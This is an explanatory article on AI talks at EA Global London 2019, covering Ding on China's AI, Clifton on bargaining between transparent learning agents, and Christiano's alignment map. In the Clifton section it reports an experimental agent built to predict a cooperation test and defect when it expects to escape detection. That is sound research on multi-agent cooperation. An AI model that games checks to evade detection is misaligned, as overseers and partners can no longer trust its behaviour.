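# AI alignment and governance talks recorded at EA Global: London 2019

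## Which AI talks were recorded at EA Global London 2019

EA Global is a conference series for people involved in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, organises the series. In 2019 it ran one conference in San Francisco in June and another in London from 18 to 20 October, at The Brewery, an events venue. CEA filmed many of the London talks and put them on YouTube. At least three deal mainly with artificial intelligence. Jeffrey Ding spoke on how outsiders should study China's AI development, Jesse Clifton on bargaining between learning algorithms that can inspect each other, and Ross Gruetzemacher on what people should mean by "transformative AI".

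An EA Global conference usually lasts two or three days and mixes talks with workshops, office hours and a lot of networking. CEA staff choose the content and decide whom to admit. EA Global (2019) aimed its programme at people who already knew effective altruism well and wanted to take on harder problems or move into new roles. For London, CEA also gathered ideas from a panel of experts in different fields, and anyone could propose a talk. A speaker at The Brewery could therefore probably assume that most listeners had already heard the argument that advanced AI might go badly wrong.

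AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users or designers want. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI in 2019, counts a system as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it misunderstands an instruction and does the job badly. He has also called this definition extremely imprecise, because nobody has a settled way to say what an AI system intends. A system's own aim may differ from the objective that engineers use to train it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but most people do not spend their lives trying to maximise it.

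AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how AI is developed and used. Its questions include who should share in the profits from AI, and how companies or states can agree to bear the cost of making their systems safe.

AI in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, was weak by present standards. That July, Noam Brown and colleagues had presented the first program to beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. It worked out its basic strategy on the equivalent of $144 of cloud computing, according to Rohin Shah's newsletter *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019). OpenAI's GPT-2 had caused the most argument among language models. Concerns about its release had led researchers to build detectors for machine-written text and to discuss when a laboratory should withhold a model.

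### The playlist and its AI talks

CEA collected the London recordings in a YouTube playlist and linked to them from the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The links include each video's position in the playlist. Clifton's talk is number 8 and Ding's is number 13. *Ross Gruetzemacher*, posted by the conference's Forum account (EA Global, 2019), links to Gruetzemacher's talk as number 27, so the playlist held at least 27 videos.

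The Forum lists twelve EA Global talks dated 18 October 2019, nine of them on subjects other than AI. Jeff Sebo made a utilitarian case for animal rights, and Will Bradshaw proposed biological ageing as a measure of animal welfare. Luisa Rodriguez estimated the likelihood and severity of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and Jacob Cates and Aron Mill discussed how to scale up industrial food production in a nuclear winter. Katherine Savoie explained how to start a charity, David Coman-Hidy talked about supportive workplaces, and Stefan Torges talked about what makes a research team disruptive. Christian Tarsney asked whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. The ninth is a fireside chat with Will MacAskill, a founder of the movement. CEA's description mentions a book on longtermism and the work of the Global Priorities Institute, but not AI.

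The 18 October date on these posts is weak evidence of when CEA published them. Gruetzemacher's post is stamped 08:22 that morning, the day the conference opened, yet its text refers to a talk that CEA had already filmed. Nine others are all stamped 18:05. CEA evidently backdated the posts to the conference, which is a reason for caution with Forum dates in general.

| Talk | Speaker's affiliation in 2019 | Position in playlist | What survives |
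|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ding, "Re-deciphering China's AI dream" | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 13 | Video and transcript |
| Jesse Clifton, "Open-source learning — a bargaining approach" | Foundational Research Institute (later the Center on Long-Term Risk) | 8 | Video and a short description |
| Ross Gruetzemacher, "Defining and unpacking transformative AI" | Auburn University | 27 | Video and a short description |

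Two of the three talks have little written record. In its post on Ross Gruetzemacher, CEA promises a transcript and invites volunteers to make one, and MacAskill's post has the same notice. Clifton's and Gruetzemacher's arguments are available in writing only in the papers each of them published around the same time, which may differ from the talks. None of the three Forum posts shows any comments.

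The count of three AI talks is also a minimum. The twelve posts and one more London talk, by the philosopher Toby Ord, account for fewer than half of the 27 or more videos, so the playlist may well include another AI talk or two.

Ord's talk mentions AI only in passing. Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, presented the themes of his forthcoming book, *The Precipice*, which is about existential risk. This is the risk of an event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a totalitarian regime that never ends. Based on the fossil record, Ord put the natural risk at no more than about one in 10,000 per century. He judged the existing man-made risks to be about 30 times larger, or roughly three in 1,000, and the emerging risks about 50 times larger again. That comes to 15 per cent, or Ord's "roughly one in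 six" for the coming century.

When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked where the one in six estimate came from, Ord answered that it was largely due to beliefs about engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and unknown dangers. He gave no separate figure for AI, said the estimate was hard to explain briefly, and did not expect every reader of the book to arrive at the same probabilities. Earlier in the exchange, he had put the risk from exploding stars something like nine orders of magnitude below that from events such as engineered pandemics or AI. Ord indicated how much weight he gave AI but did not argue for it, and the talk can't usefully be counted among the conference's AI talks.

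### AI talks that belong to San Francisco

Several better-known AI talks are labelled "EA Global 2019" or list no venue, and a reader could easily mistake them for London talks. EA Global held its San Francisco conference on 21–23 June, so a talk's date is usually enough to tell which event it came from.

Cullen O'Keefe (2019) presented *The Windfall Clause* on 23 June, the last day of the San Francisco conference. O'Keefe, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies make a binding promise, before any of them earns extreme profits, to share those profits. O'Keefe suggested a rough threshold of annual profits in the trillions of dollars, or above one per cent of the world's output, with marginal rates that rise with profits, as in income tax.

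Ought, a research nonprofit, labelled its talk only as "EA Global 2019", but it published the transcript on 1 August, eleven weeks before the London conference opened. The talk was about open-ended questions, such as whether a patient should have a particular medical procedure. Engineers know how to train a machine learning system when they have a clear measure of success or can easily give feedback on its answers, but they have neither for these questions. Ought was running experiments with human participants to learn how people might still delegate them.

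Paul Christiano's "Current work in AI alignment", the talk people are most likely to look for here, was almost certainly given at EA Global: San Francisco 2019, not in London. The EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* page lists the transcript under 3 April 2020, and some bibliographies repeat that publication date as the date of the talk. But Christiano had already shared the slides of "a talk I gave at EA Global 2019" in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), posted on LessWrong on 13 October 2019, five days before the London conference began at The Brewery. The slides and the transcript plainly belong to the same talk, since both place intent alignment within a larger effort to make AI go well and then break it down in the same way. San Francisco hosted the only other EA Global conference that year.

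The talk is still worth summarising because its map of the field helps to place the London talks. Christiano divides the goal of making AI go well into three tasks, which are making AI systems competent, making them aligned, and coping with their impact on the world. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) argues that competence may well improve with time, but that alignment is a separate problem that will probably persist as systems become more capable. Alignment may also carry a tax, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry defines as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. One response is to get people to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing algorithms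 without losing performance. Work on reducing the tax divides into outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that rewards the right behaviour, and inner alignment, which means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective. Christiano spent most of his own time on this technical work. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and, by the time of an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, had moved to the Alignment Research Center.

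Shah, an alignment researcher, broadly accepted the division. He argued that a system with the right motivation will hopefully check with people before it does anything unusual and irreversible, which makes the reliability of its other abilities less important. He also noted that policy work appears in two places on the map, since governments and companies can help pay the alignment tax as well as manage the consequences of AI. Better coordination often serves both purposes, and he gave the dispute over GPT-2 as an example. His main reservation was that Christiano had learning systems in mind, and the same map might not suit the risks from a powerful system that worked by deduction.

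Researchers disagree more seriously about situations involving many AI systems and many people. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in 2020 that systems which each serve their own user faithfully can still do great damage through their interactions, and that this problem needs its own research. Christiano agreed that aligning individual systems would leave important problems unsolved, but seemed to doubt that researchers needed to study the case of many systems and users separately before they had solved the simpler one. Shah thought courts, regulators and other existing institutions were better placed than technical researchers to handle most of the remaining problems. Clifton's London talk belongs to this disputed area because it treats the interaction between AI systems as a technical problem that researchers can work on in advance. Ding's and Gruetzemacher's talks fit more easily under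 Christiano's third heading, coping with AI's impact.

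## Jeffrey Ding on how to study China's AI development

In 2019 Jeffrey Ding was a doctoral student at Oxford and the lead China researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. He also wrote ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations from Chinese writing about AI. His London talk, "Re-deciphering China's AI dream", criticised how people studied China's AI development, starting with his own mistakes. *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes about 21 minutes of the talk and an interview Ding gave at the conference shortly before he spoke.

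Ding called China an "indispensable nation" for AI governance, borrowing a phrase Madeleine Albright had used for the United States. China was by most accounts the world's second power, and its internet companies did a lot of AI research. Even people who doubted its capabilities had a reason to study them, because other countries were acting on their picture of China, accurate or not. Mark Zuckerberg's leaked testimony notes, for example, included competition with China as an argument against breaking up Facebook.

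### The 2018 report and its index

The talk revised an earlier paper, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), which disputed four common beliefs. It argued that China's AI planning began before the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national plan in July 2017. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and a central government plan from 2016 already ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks. The paper also argued that Beijing did not direct everything from the top, because ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests. It disputed the claims that China was winning an AI arms race and that hardly anyone there discussed AI safety or ethics. Tencent's research institute, for example, had published a book calling for strong regulation of AI. In the interview, Ding added that censorship kept some subjects off limits,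 including the use of facial recognition against ethnic minorities.

To test the arms race claim, Ding built an "AI Potential Index", which estimated each country's share of the world's AI capabilities from four drivers.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China's share of world total | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8% | 46.2% |
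| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in them; startup funding | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Index score (average) | | 17 | 33 |

China therefore scored about half as high as the United States. Ding weighted the drivers equally, but he reported that the two countries would draw level only if data counted for more than four times as much as each of the other drivers. Solving the equation directly from the averages gives about 5.2 times. The ranking was fairly robust to the weights but much less robust to the choice of measures. Ding had used the number of mobile phone users to measure data only because he could not find a figure for the American share of the world's data. Another input, China's share of global funding for AI startups, had jumped from 11.3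 per cent to 48 per cent in a single year.

Ding's colleagues had debated whether he should publish the index. In October 2019 he told the London audience that it was "not a good approximation". He had meant it as a first rough picture of what a country could do if it devoted all its resources to building advanced AI. The index doesn't help with most practical questions, which are narrower. For example, he told Wiblin that the number of people with mobile phones makes no meaningful difference to which country gets a head start on autonomous vehicles.

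### "Deep and wide"

Ding called the underlying mistake the technology abstraction problem. People treat AI as one thing, although the term covers mathematical methods, software, chips and finished products. The US Department of Commerce had made the same mistake in a proposed rule on export controls. It listed AI as one of 14 categories of emerging technology, alongside robotics and advanced surveillance, both of which use AI.

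Ding asked the audience to think of technology as "deep and wide". Depth refers to three layers. The foundation layer includes the open-source frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, that engineers use to build AI systems. The technology layer above it consists of algorithms that companies license to one another, and the application layer on top consists of products such as smart speakers. Width refers to the different fields in which people use AI. Chinese companies will naturally tend to lead in processing Chinese text, but that is little evidence of how well they handle English, so a claim that one country leads in "language processing" is incomplete unless it specifies the language.

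Ding said that US companies had developed 66 per cent of the software in the foundation layer, a figure he credited to a white paper he did not name. He mentioned it while describing his written testimony of June 2019 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, so the testimony is the first place to look for the reference. The figure does not measure how much people use the software. Ding cared about it because companies benefit when their frameworks are popular, since outside programmers improve the software and engineers who have learned it are easier to recruit.

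### Lenovo and the 5G vote

The China abstraction problem is the habit of treating a country of more than a billion people as a single actor. Ding illustrated it with technical standards, which can be worth billions of dollars to the companies whose technology they adopt. He said that Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, voted for the American company Qualcomm on a 5G standard for "polar coding". When the vote leaked, he said, Lenovo had to apologise publicly and say it had not really voted against Huawei.

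Several of these details are wrong, at least as the rough transcript gives them. Huawei proposed polar coding, while Qualcomm led the supporters of a rival method, LDPC. Both methods protect data from errors in transmission. TechNode (2018) traced the votes through the meetings of 3GPP, the body that sets mobile standards, in the second half of 2016. In the vote on the channel that carries users' data, Lenovo supported LDPC, which won. Only Huawei voted for polar coding by itself, and most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of the two. In November, Lenovo supported polar coding in a separate vote on the other part of the standard, and polar coding won.

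The voting records had apparently been public all along, so there was no leak either. They went viral in May 2018 after a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Washington had just banned American suppliers from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded with an open letter defending the company's conduct rather than apologising for it. According to Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), Liu's stated reasons for siding with Huawei in November were to protect the company's interests and to safeguard national and industrial development.

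The corrected story still supports Ding. A large Chinese company voted against a Chinese rival's technology, and China Policy's *global 5G standards* quotes a Lenovo vice president saying that many other Chinese companies had also backed LDPC. Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reports that nearly 100 Chinese companies and their founders, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, took Lenovo's side. But the story also has a lesson that Ding left out. Nationalist anger forced a private company to explain its commercial choices in patriotic terms, and companies that saw this may well vote differently next time.

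### Three techno-nationalist beliefs

Such abstractions encourage techno-nationalism, the belief that nation states compete over technology and each needs its own technological strength. Ding credited the term to Robert Reich, later President Clinton's labour secretary, who had used it to describe American policy towards Japan. Ding split techno-nationalism into three beliefs and thought each was reasonable up to a point.

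The first is that technological strength drives competition between states. Ding thought most countries believed this, but he criticized commentators who called China's progress a "Sputnik moment" without saying what the race was for. It might be a particular weapon, better military logistics and communications, or the use of AI throughout industry. A missile gap made sense in the Cold War because analysts could count missiles, but nobody can count AI that way.

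The second belief, techno-independence, is that a country needs some technological autonomy. In a mild form, this just means having more than one supplier of computer chips. Ding objected to the extreme form, such as a recommendation by a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that the United States suspend all scientific and technical cooperation with China. Ding expected this to hurt American companies and close a useful channel for building trust. He cited research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista on the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists held private talks that Evangelista thought had been crucial in reducing Cold War tensions.

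Finally, techno-nationalists assume that the nation state is the right unit for technology policy. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had written that countries that depended on foreign companies for AI would have to negotiate with those companies' governments. Ding replied that companies like Google and Facebook have their own interests abroad and do not see themselves as arms of the state. He also guessed that nearly everyone in the room believed national spending on research raises national growth. Scholars dispute this, he said, because knowledge crosses borders easily, so the country paying for research may not capture the benefit.

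Wiblin asked whether Beijing might pressure a country whose phone network ran on Huawei equipment, and Ding called the concern legitimate. He said Huawei would lose the trust of customers around the world if it ever gave in to a demand from Beijing to help. That makes such pressure less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

### Machine tools and the industrial internet

Ding then used a historical example to illustrate a less abstract approach. In the late nineteenth century the United States and Germany overtook Britain in industrial power. Ding disagreed with the usual explanation that they did so by leading in new industries, especially electricity, chemicals and steel. His main objection was that these industries took decades to spread and probably did little for productivity until after 1914, by which time Britain had already fallen behind.

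Ding gave more weight to what historians call the American system of manufacture. Turret lathes and milling machines could cut metal parts precisely enough to make them interchangeable. Manufacturers used the method for firearms, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, so the gains spread across many industries, though few people outside the factories noticed.

Ding suggested that anyone looking for a modern equivalent in China might start with the industrial internet, which connects the machines on a factory floor so that they exchange data and managers can predict when each one needs maintenance. CASIC, a state-owned aerospace group, had built a platform for this and was competing with Siemens and General Electric. But it had signed a cooperation agreement with Siemens, and Xi Jinping and Angela Merkel both attended the ceremony. Ding took this as a sign of how important the two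 governments thought the technology was, and as a reminder that companies from rival countries often work together.

The example was only a suggestion. Ding gave no figures on how many Chinese factories used such platforms or whether those factories had become more productive.

### From the talk to a theory of diffusion

He developed the historical argument in his Oxford thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*, and then in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Both concern general purpose technologies, which spread through most of an economy and keep improving, as electricity did. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the advantage, wherever it was invented. According to the standard "leading sector" theory, by contrast, a country gains most by dominating innovation in a new industry early on and collecting monopoly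 profits. On a 2024 podcast from ITIF, the think tank he had criticised in London, he described a decades-long contest between countries to get new technology into small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa, where he grew up.

Spreading a technology takes many people who can adapt it to ordinary uses. Ding calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". In the first industrial revolution it included mechanics' institutes with evening lectures, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science. Japan is his main test case. In the 1980s it led in consumer electronics, and according to the leading sector theory, this should have carried it past the United States. But computers spread faster through American businesses, and Japan never caught up.

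Ding then applied the theory to China and was more pessimistic about its prospects than he had hinted in the talk. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he cites China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. He told The Wire China that the United States was better than China at spreading important technologies.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. In it, the political scientist Daniel Drezner found the history persuasive but doubted that anybody could use the theory, because it works only in retrospect. He argued that nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general purpose, and that the benefits arrive so late that politicians have little incentive to plan for them. Ding answered that researchers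 can look for early signs, such as by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. He also thought the theory could at least tell governments what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who might become AI engineers in the United States. As for political incentives, he said that putting the findings into practice was the policymakers' job.

David Kang, another of the reviewers, argued that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, would need only a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replied that a great power needs efficiency as well as size. Japan's economy had reached 71 per cent of the American one in the early 1990s, and China's is now at around 65 per cent. This answers Kang's point about Japan better than his point about China. Kang had also cited the book's figure that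 rising productivity accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Ding replied that China's productivity is still far below America's, which addresses its level rather than the growth Kang was asking about.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own spread. This doubt may matter more than the previous two, because skill infrastructure is central to Ding's theory and would be much less important if AI systems could do the work of adapting AI to each business. Ding did not address the question in his reply.

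### What can be counted, and what has held up

The obvious weakness in Ding's contrast between AI and missiles is that AI runs on chips, which can be counted. He partly conceded this when Wiblin asked about computing power in the interview, calling it "a very salient lever of influence" and saying it would still be possible to track how much of it people had. American export controls depend on being able to track it. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that the controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security position.

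However, a count of chips measures only one input to AI. Rai (2026), in *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, reported in April that Chinese developers had nearly matched the best models without the most powerful hardware. An analyst who counted only chips would therefore have underestimated Chinese models. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips. The theory of diffusion doesn't settle whether the controls are wise either. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that his argument was mainly about economic growth and applied less to other ways AI might affect national security, so someone could accept everything he says about machine tools and still support the controls for fear of Chinese military AI.

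The estimate that China had half of America's capabilities is now misleading if applied to models. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, notes that the model Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can compete with leading American models on benchmarks. Ding's division into layers has held up much better. Kumail Shah (2025), in *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals*, reported that Chinese open models had accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads over the past year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. This does not contradict the 66 per cent in Ding's talk, which was about the software used to build models, because the United States can lead in one layer while China leads in another.

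The commercial logic is also the one Ding described in 2019, except that Chinese companies now benefit from it. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) describes how wide use of China's open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, by He, argues that China's openness rests on conditions that may not last, so the advantage may be temporary.

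Ding's warning against treating China as a single actor is still useful, although Washington has not paid it much attention. In April 2026 a House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One witness, Chan (2026), testified that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence and described an effort that ran from chips to applications. Local governments carry out much of that effort. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard gives the example of Liuzhou, which invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car supply chains. Private companies matter too, as state-linked organisations account for only about a quarter of registered generative AI services. But the institute also describes local officials quickly turning central targets into their own mandates, which suggests more coordination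 than Ding's talk implied.

His judgement that the United States is better at spreading AI looks less secure than it did. According to China Innovation Watch, 42.8 per cent of China's population had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up 25 percentage points in a year. The American figure was 54.6 per cent, up about 10 points, but it covers only working-age adults, so the real gap is probably smaller. Neither figure is a good measure of AI use in factories or small businesses, which the theory is about. The Wire China points out that even ordinary use is hard to measure, partly because anyone can download and adapt Qwen or DeepSeek.

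Chinese policy has moved towards Ding's position. Drezner took from the 2024 book that China was obsessed with leading sectors, but Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* describes a national plan that plays down frontier AI and concentrates on getting AI into manufacturing, healthcare and finance. An essay in American Affairs suggests that this may be a sincere and well-founded judgement about where the benefits will come from, and not just a way of settling for second place. Singer thinks the plan could produce great growth but also social unrest. Ding told the South China Morning Post, in an interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), that he expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, so a year or two of adoption figures can't refute his view and can do little to confirm it.

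## Jesse Clifton on bargaining between transparent learning algorithms

Jesse Clifton, then a PhD candidate in statistics at North Carolina State University, asked how AI systems that work for different people should deal with each other. The talk's published description starts from the idea that AI systems are much more transparent to one another than people are, because they can share information about their reward functions, the rules that score their behaviour and drive their actions. "Open-source learning algorithms", meaning algorithms that other agents can inspect, whatever their software licence, could use this transparency to strike bargains that benefit everyone involved.

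The talk has no transcript, so the technical account has to come from Clifton's papers. The main one is *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché 2020), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists as a working paper from October 2020. An earlier draft, from June 2020, deals more directly with transparent agents. In December 2019, two months after the conference, Clifton also published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict, with sections on credibility and peaceful bargaining.

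### Programs that read each other's code

A Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the basic idea, here with numbers that do not come from the talk. Two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each.

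In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Each player then earns 3. If one player instead submits any program with different text, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, a set of programs, each able to read the others, from which no player gains by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation.

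Cooperating only with exact copies is brittle. If one programmer renames a variable, two programs that behave identically will defect against each other, and two companies working separately would almost never write the same text. Programs could instead look for proofs about each other's behaviour. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When this program meets its own copy, the reasoning looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement. Given a long enough search, both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. Nobody can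 exploit them, because they never cooperate without a proof that the opponent will too.

Proofs have worked less well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Programs can also simulate their opponents, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution was to give each program a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

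### From programs to learning algorithms

A learning algorithm is harder to assess than a fixed program because it keeps changing its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Clifton and Riché therefore separate two games. In the base game, the agents act in an environment and collect rewards. In the learning game, each agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, chooses a learning algorithm at the outset and receives the algorithm's long-run average reward.

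Write V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for the first principal's average reward when the two principals deploy the algorithms σ₁ and σ₂, and V₂ for the second's. The pair is a learning equilibrium if, for every alternative σ₁′ and σ₂′,

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂).

This is Tennenholtz's condition with learning algorithms in place of programs. It is stricter than the test in earlier work, which checked only whether two learners settle into an equilibrium of the base game. Even if they do, a principal might do better by deploying a different learner, perhaps one designed to exploit how the other agent learns.

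A learning game usually has many equilibria, so the agents need a way to choose among them. Clifton and Riché use a welfare function, which gives each outcome a single score. The simplest adds up the two payoffs. Another, the Nash product, subtracts from each side's payoff what that side would get if talks failed, then multiplies the two gains.

*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, the June draft by Clifton and Riché, works out the transparent case, in which each agent can verify whether the other's actions are the ones an agreed algorithm would have produced. The agents divide time into blocks. In the first part of a block they learn which pair of policies maximises the welfare function, and they follow those policies for the rest of it. If one agent deviates, the other spends the next block learning and then using a policy that minimises the deviator's best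 possible payoff, after which it returns to cooperating. The threat deters deviation as long as the punished agent earns less than it would have by cooperating. Permanent punishment would also deter deviation, but Clifton and Riché wanted a more forgiving scheme.

They prove that, under certain conditions, two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium and reach an outcome that is at least a local maximum of the welfare function. One condition is ergodicity, which roughly means that the effects of early events fade, so no single action does permanent damage. They call this condition unrealistic and say it is perhaps the framework's most important shortcoming. It excludes many of the conflicts people worry about most, since an agent that could disable its rival with one surprise attack would have no reason to fear what its rival might do in the next block.

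The experiments in both papers involve a harder case, where agents see each other's actions but not the policies behind them. Clifton and Riché's algorithm, "learning tit-for-tat", compares two explanations of the other agent's recent behaviour, one that it is learning to maximise the sum of rewards and the other that it may be doing anything. If the first fits clearly worse, the algorithm punishes the other agent for one episode.

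Two copies of the algorithm learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithm also punished a purely selfish learner, which considerably reduced its own payoff. In October, Clifton and Riché added an opponent that tried to predict the test and defected when it expected to escape detection. The payoff per step was −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When each principal chose the best available version of its agent, the equilibrium payoffs over 4,000 steps were −1.23 for the principal using learning tit-for-tat and −1.08 for the one free to exploit it. Cooperation returned over longer runs.

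The test could also mistake cooperation for defection. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Several routes to a coin may be equally short, so an agent that took an unexpected one could look like a defector. Clifton and Riché had to adjust their method to prevent this. An agent that could read the other's policy would not have to guess, which is a good argument for transparency, but neither paper includes an experiment measuring how much it helps.

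### Choosing between bargains

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes bargaining look easier than it is because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a later note that Clifton co-wrote with Stastny, Treutlein and others, points out that researchers usually test learning agents in environments that share this feature. Agents trained separately run into trouble when there are several cooperative outcomes and each agent prefers a different one.

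Here is a second illustration, again not taken from the talk.

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 14 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the sum will aim for A, and one that maximises the Nash product will aim for B. Even though each can read the other's code perfectly and see which rule it follows, under Clifton and Riché's scheme each would treat the other's choice as a deviation and punish it. Both could end up with nothing.

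The principals also have a stake in which rule they use, since the first does better under the sum and the second under the Nash product. An argument about fairness may therefore just be the original dispute in another form. Both rules can also be manipulated. Rewards have no natural unit, so the second principal could double its figures to 4 and 7, and the sum would then favour B by 11 to 10. Doubling doesn't change which option the Nash product favours, but the product depends on what each side gets without a deal. If the first principal could convince the second that its own payoff without a deal was 1.5, the product would favour A by 9 to 8.75.

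Clifton and Riché assumed that the agents know each other's reward functions, and said this was perhaps their most restrictive assumption. They left the incentive to misrepresent rewards as an open problem. Letting agents inspect each other's reward functions would stop some lies, but a principal could still build exaggerated rewards into its agent beforehand.

Their preferred solution was for the principals to agree on a welfare function before deployment. In June, Clifton and Riché had described choosing the function as an ethical judgement for the humans involved, and suggested that researchers might design algorithms that could bargain over it. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) proposes a method for searching among welfare functions. None of this helps much if the principals never talk and each expects to get its own way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the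 Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why binding commitments don't remove the difficulty either. Players can commit to almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could get alone. But to agree on a particular outcome, they may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal.

### Making disagreement less costly

Clifton's later work tries to limit the damage when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have played, and makes at least one of them better off in some cases. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate the idea with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth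 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may submit a program that always insists on that principal's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way. Both then get 0, even though the programs can read each other.

The proposed solution is to wrap each program in a renegotiation procedure. The procedure first checks whether the other program also renegotiates, then works out what the two original programs would have done. If that outcome is wasteful and both procedures select the same improvement on it, the programs play the improvement. Otherwise, they play the original outcome. In the meeting example, both procedures could replace any clash with slot 3.

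Principals might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power, or might disagree about which improvement to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues address the first problem by showing that a principal loses nothing by using some renegotiation program, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They address the second by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program offers. Under similar assumptions, and if principals prefer the more accommodating of two equally good programs, each principal gets at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

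In the meeting example this minimum is 1 each. For outcomes A and B above, it would be 4 for the first agent and 2 for the second, provided they can use a shared lottery, which could pick A with probability 6/13, B with probability 4/13 and disagreement with probability 3/13. That is wasteful compared with either bargain but far better than nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their method can't guarantee more than this minimum, so the agents may still fail to divide the remaining gains.

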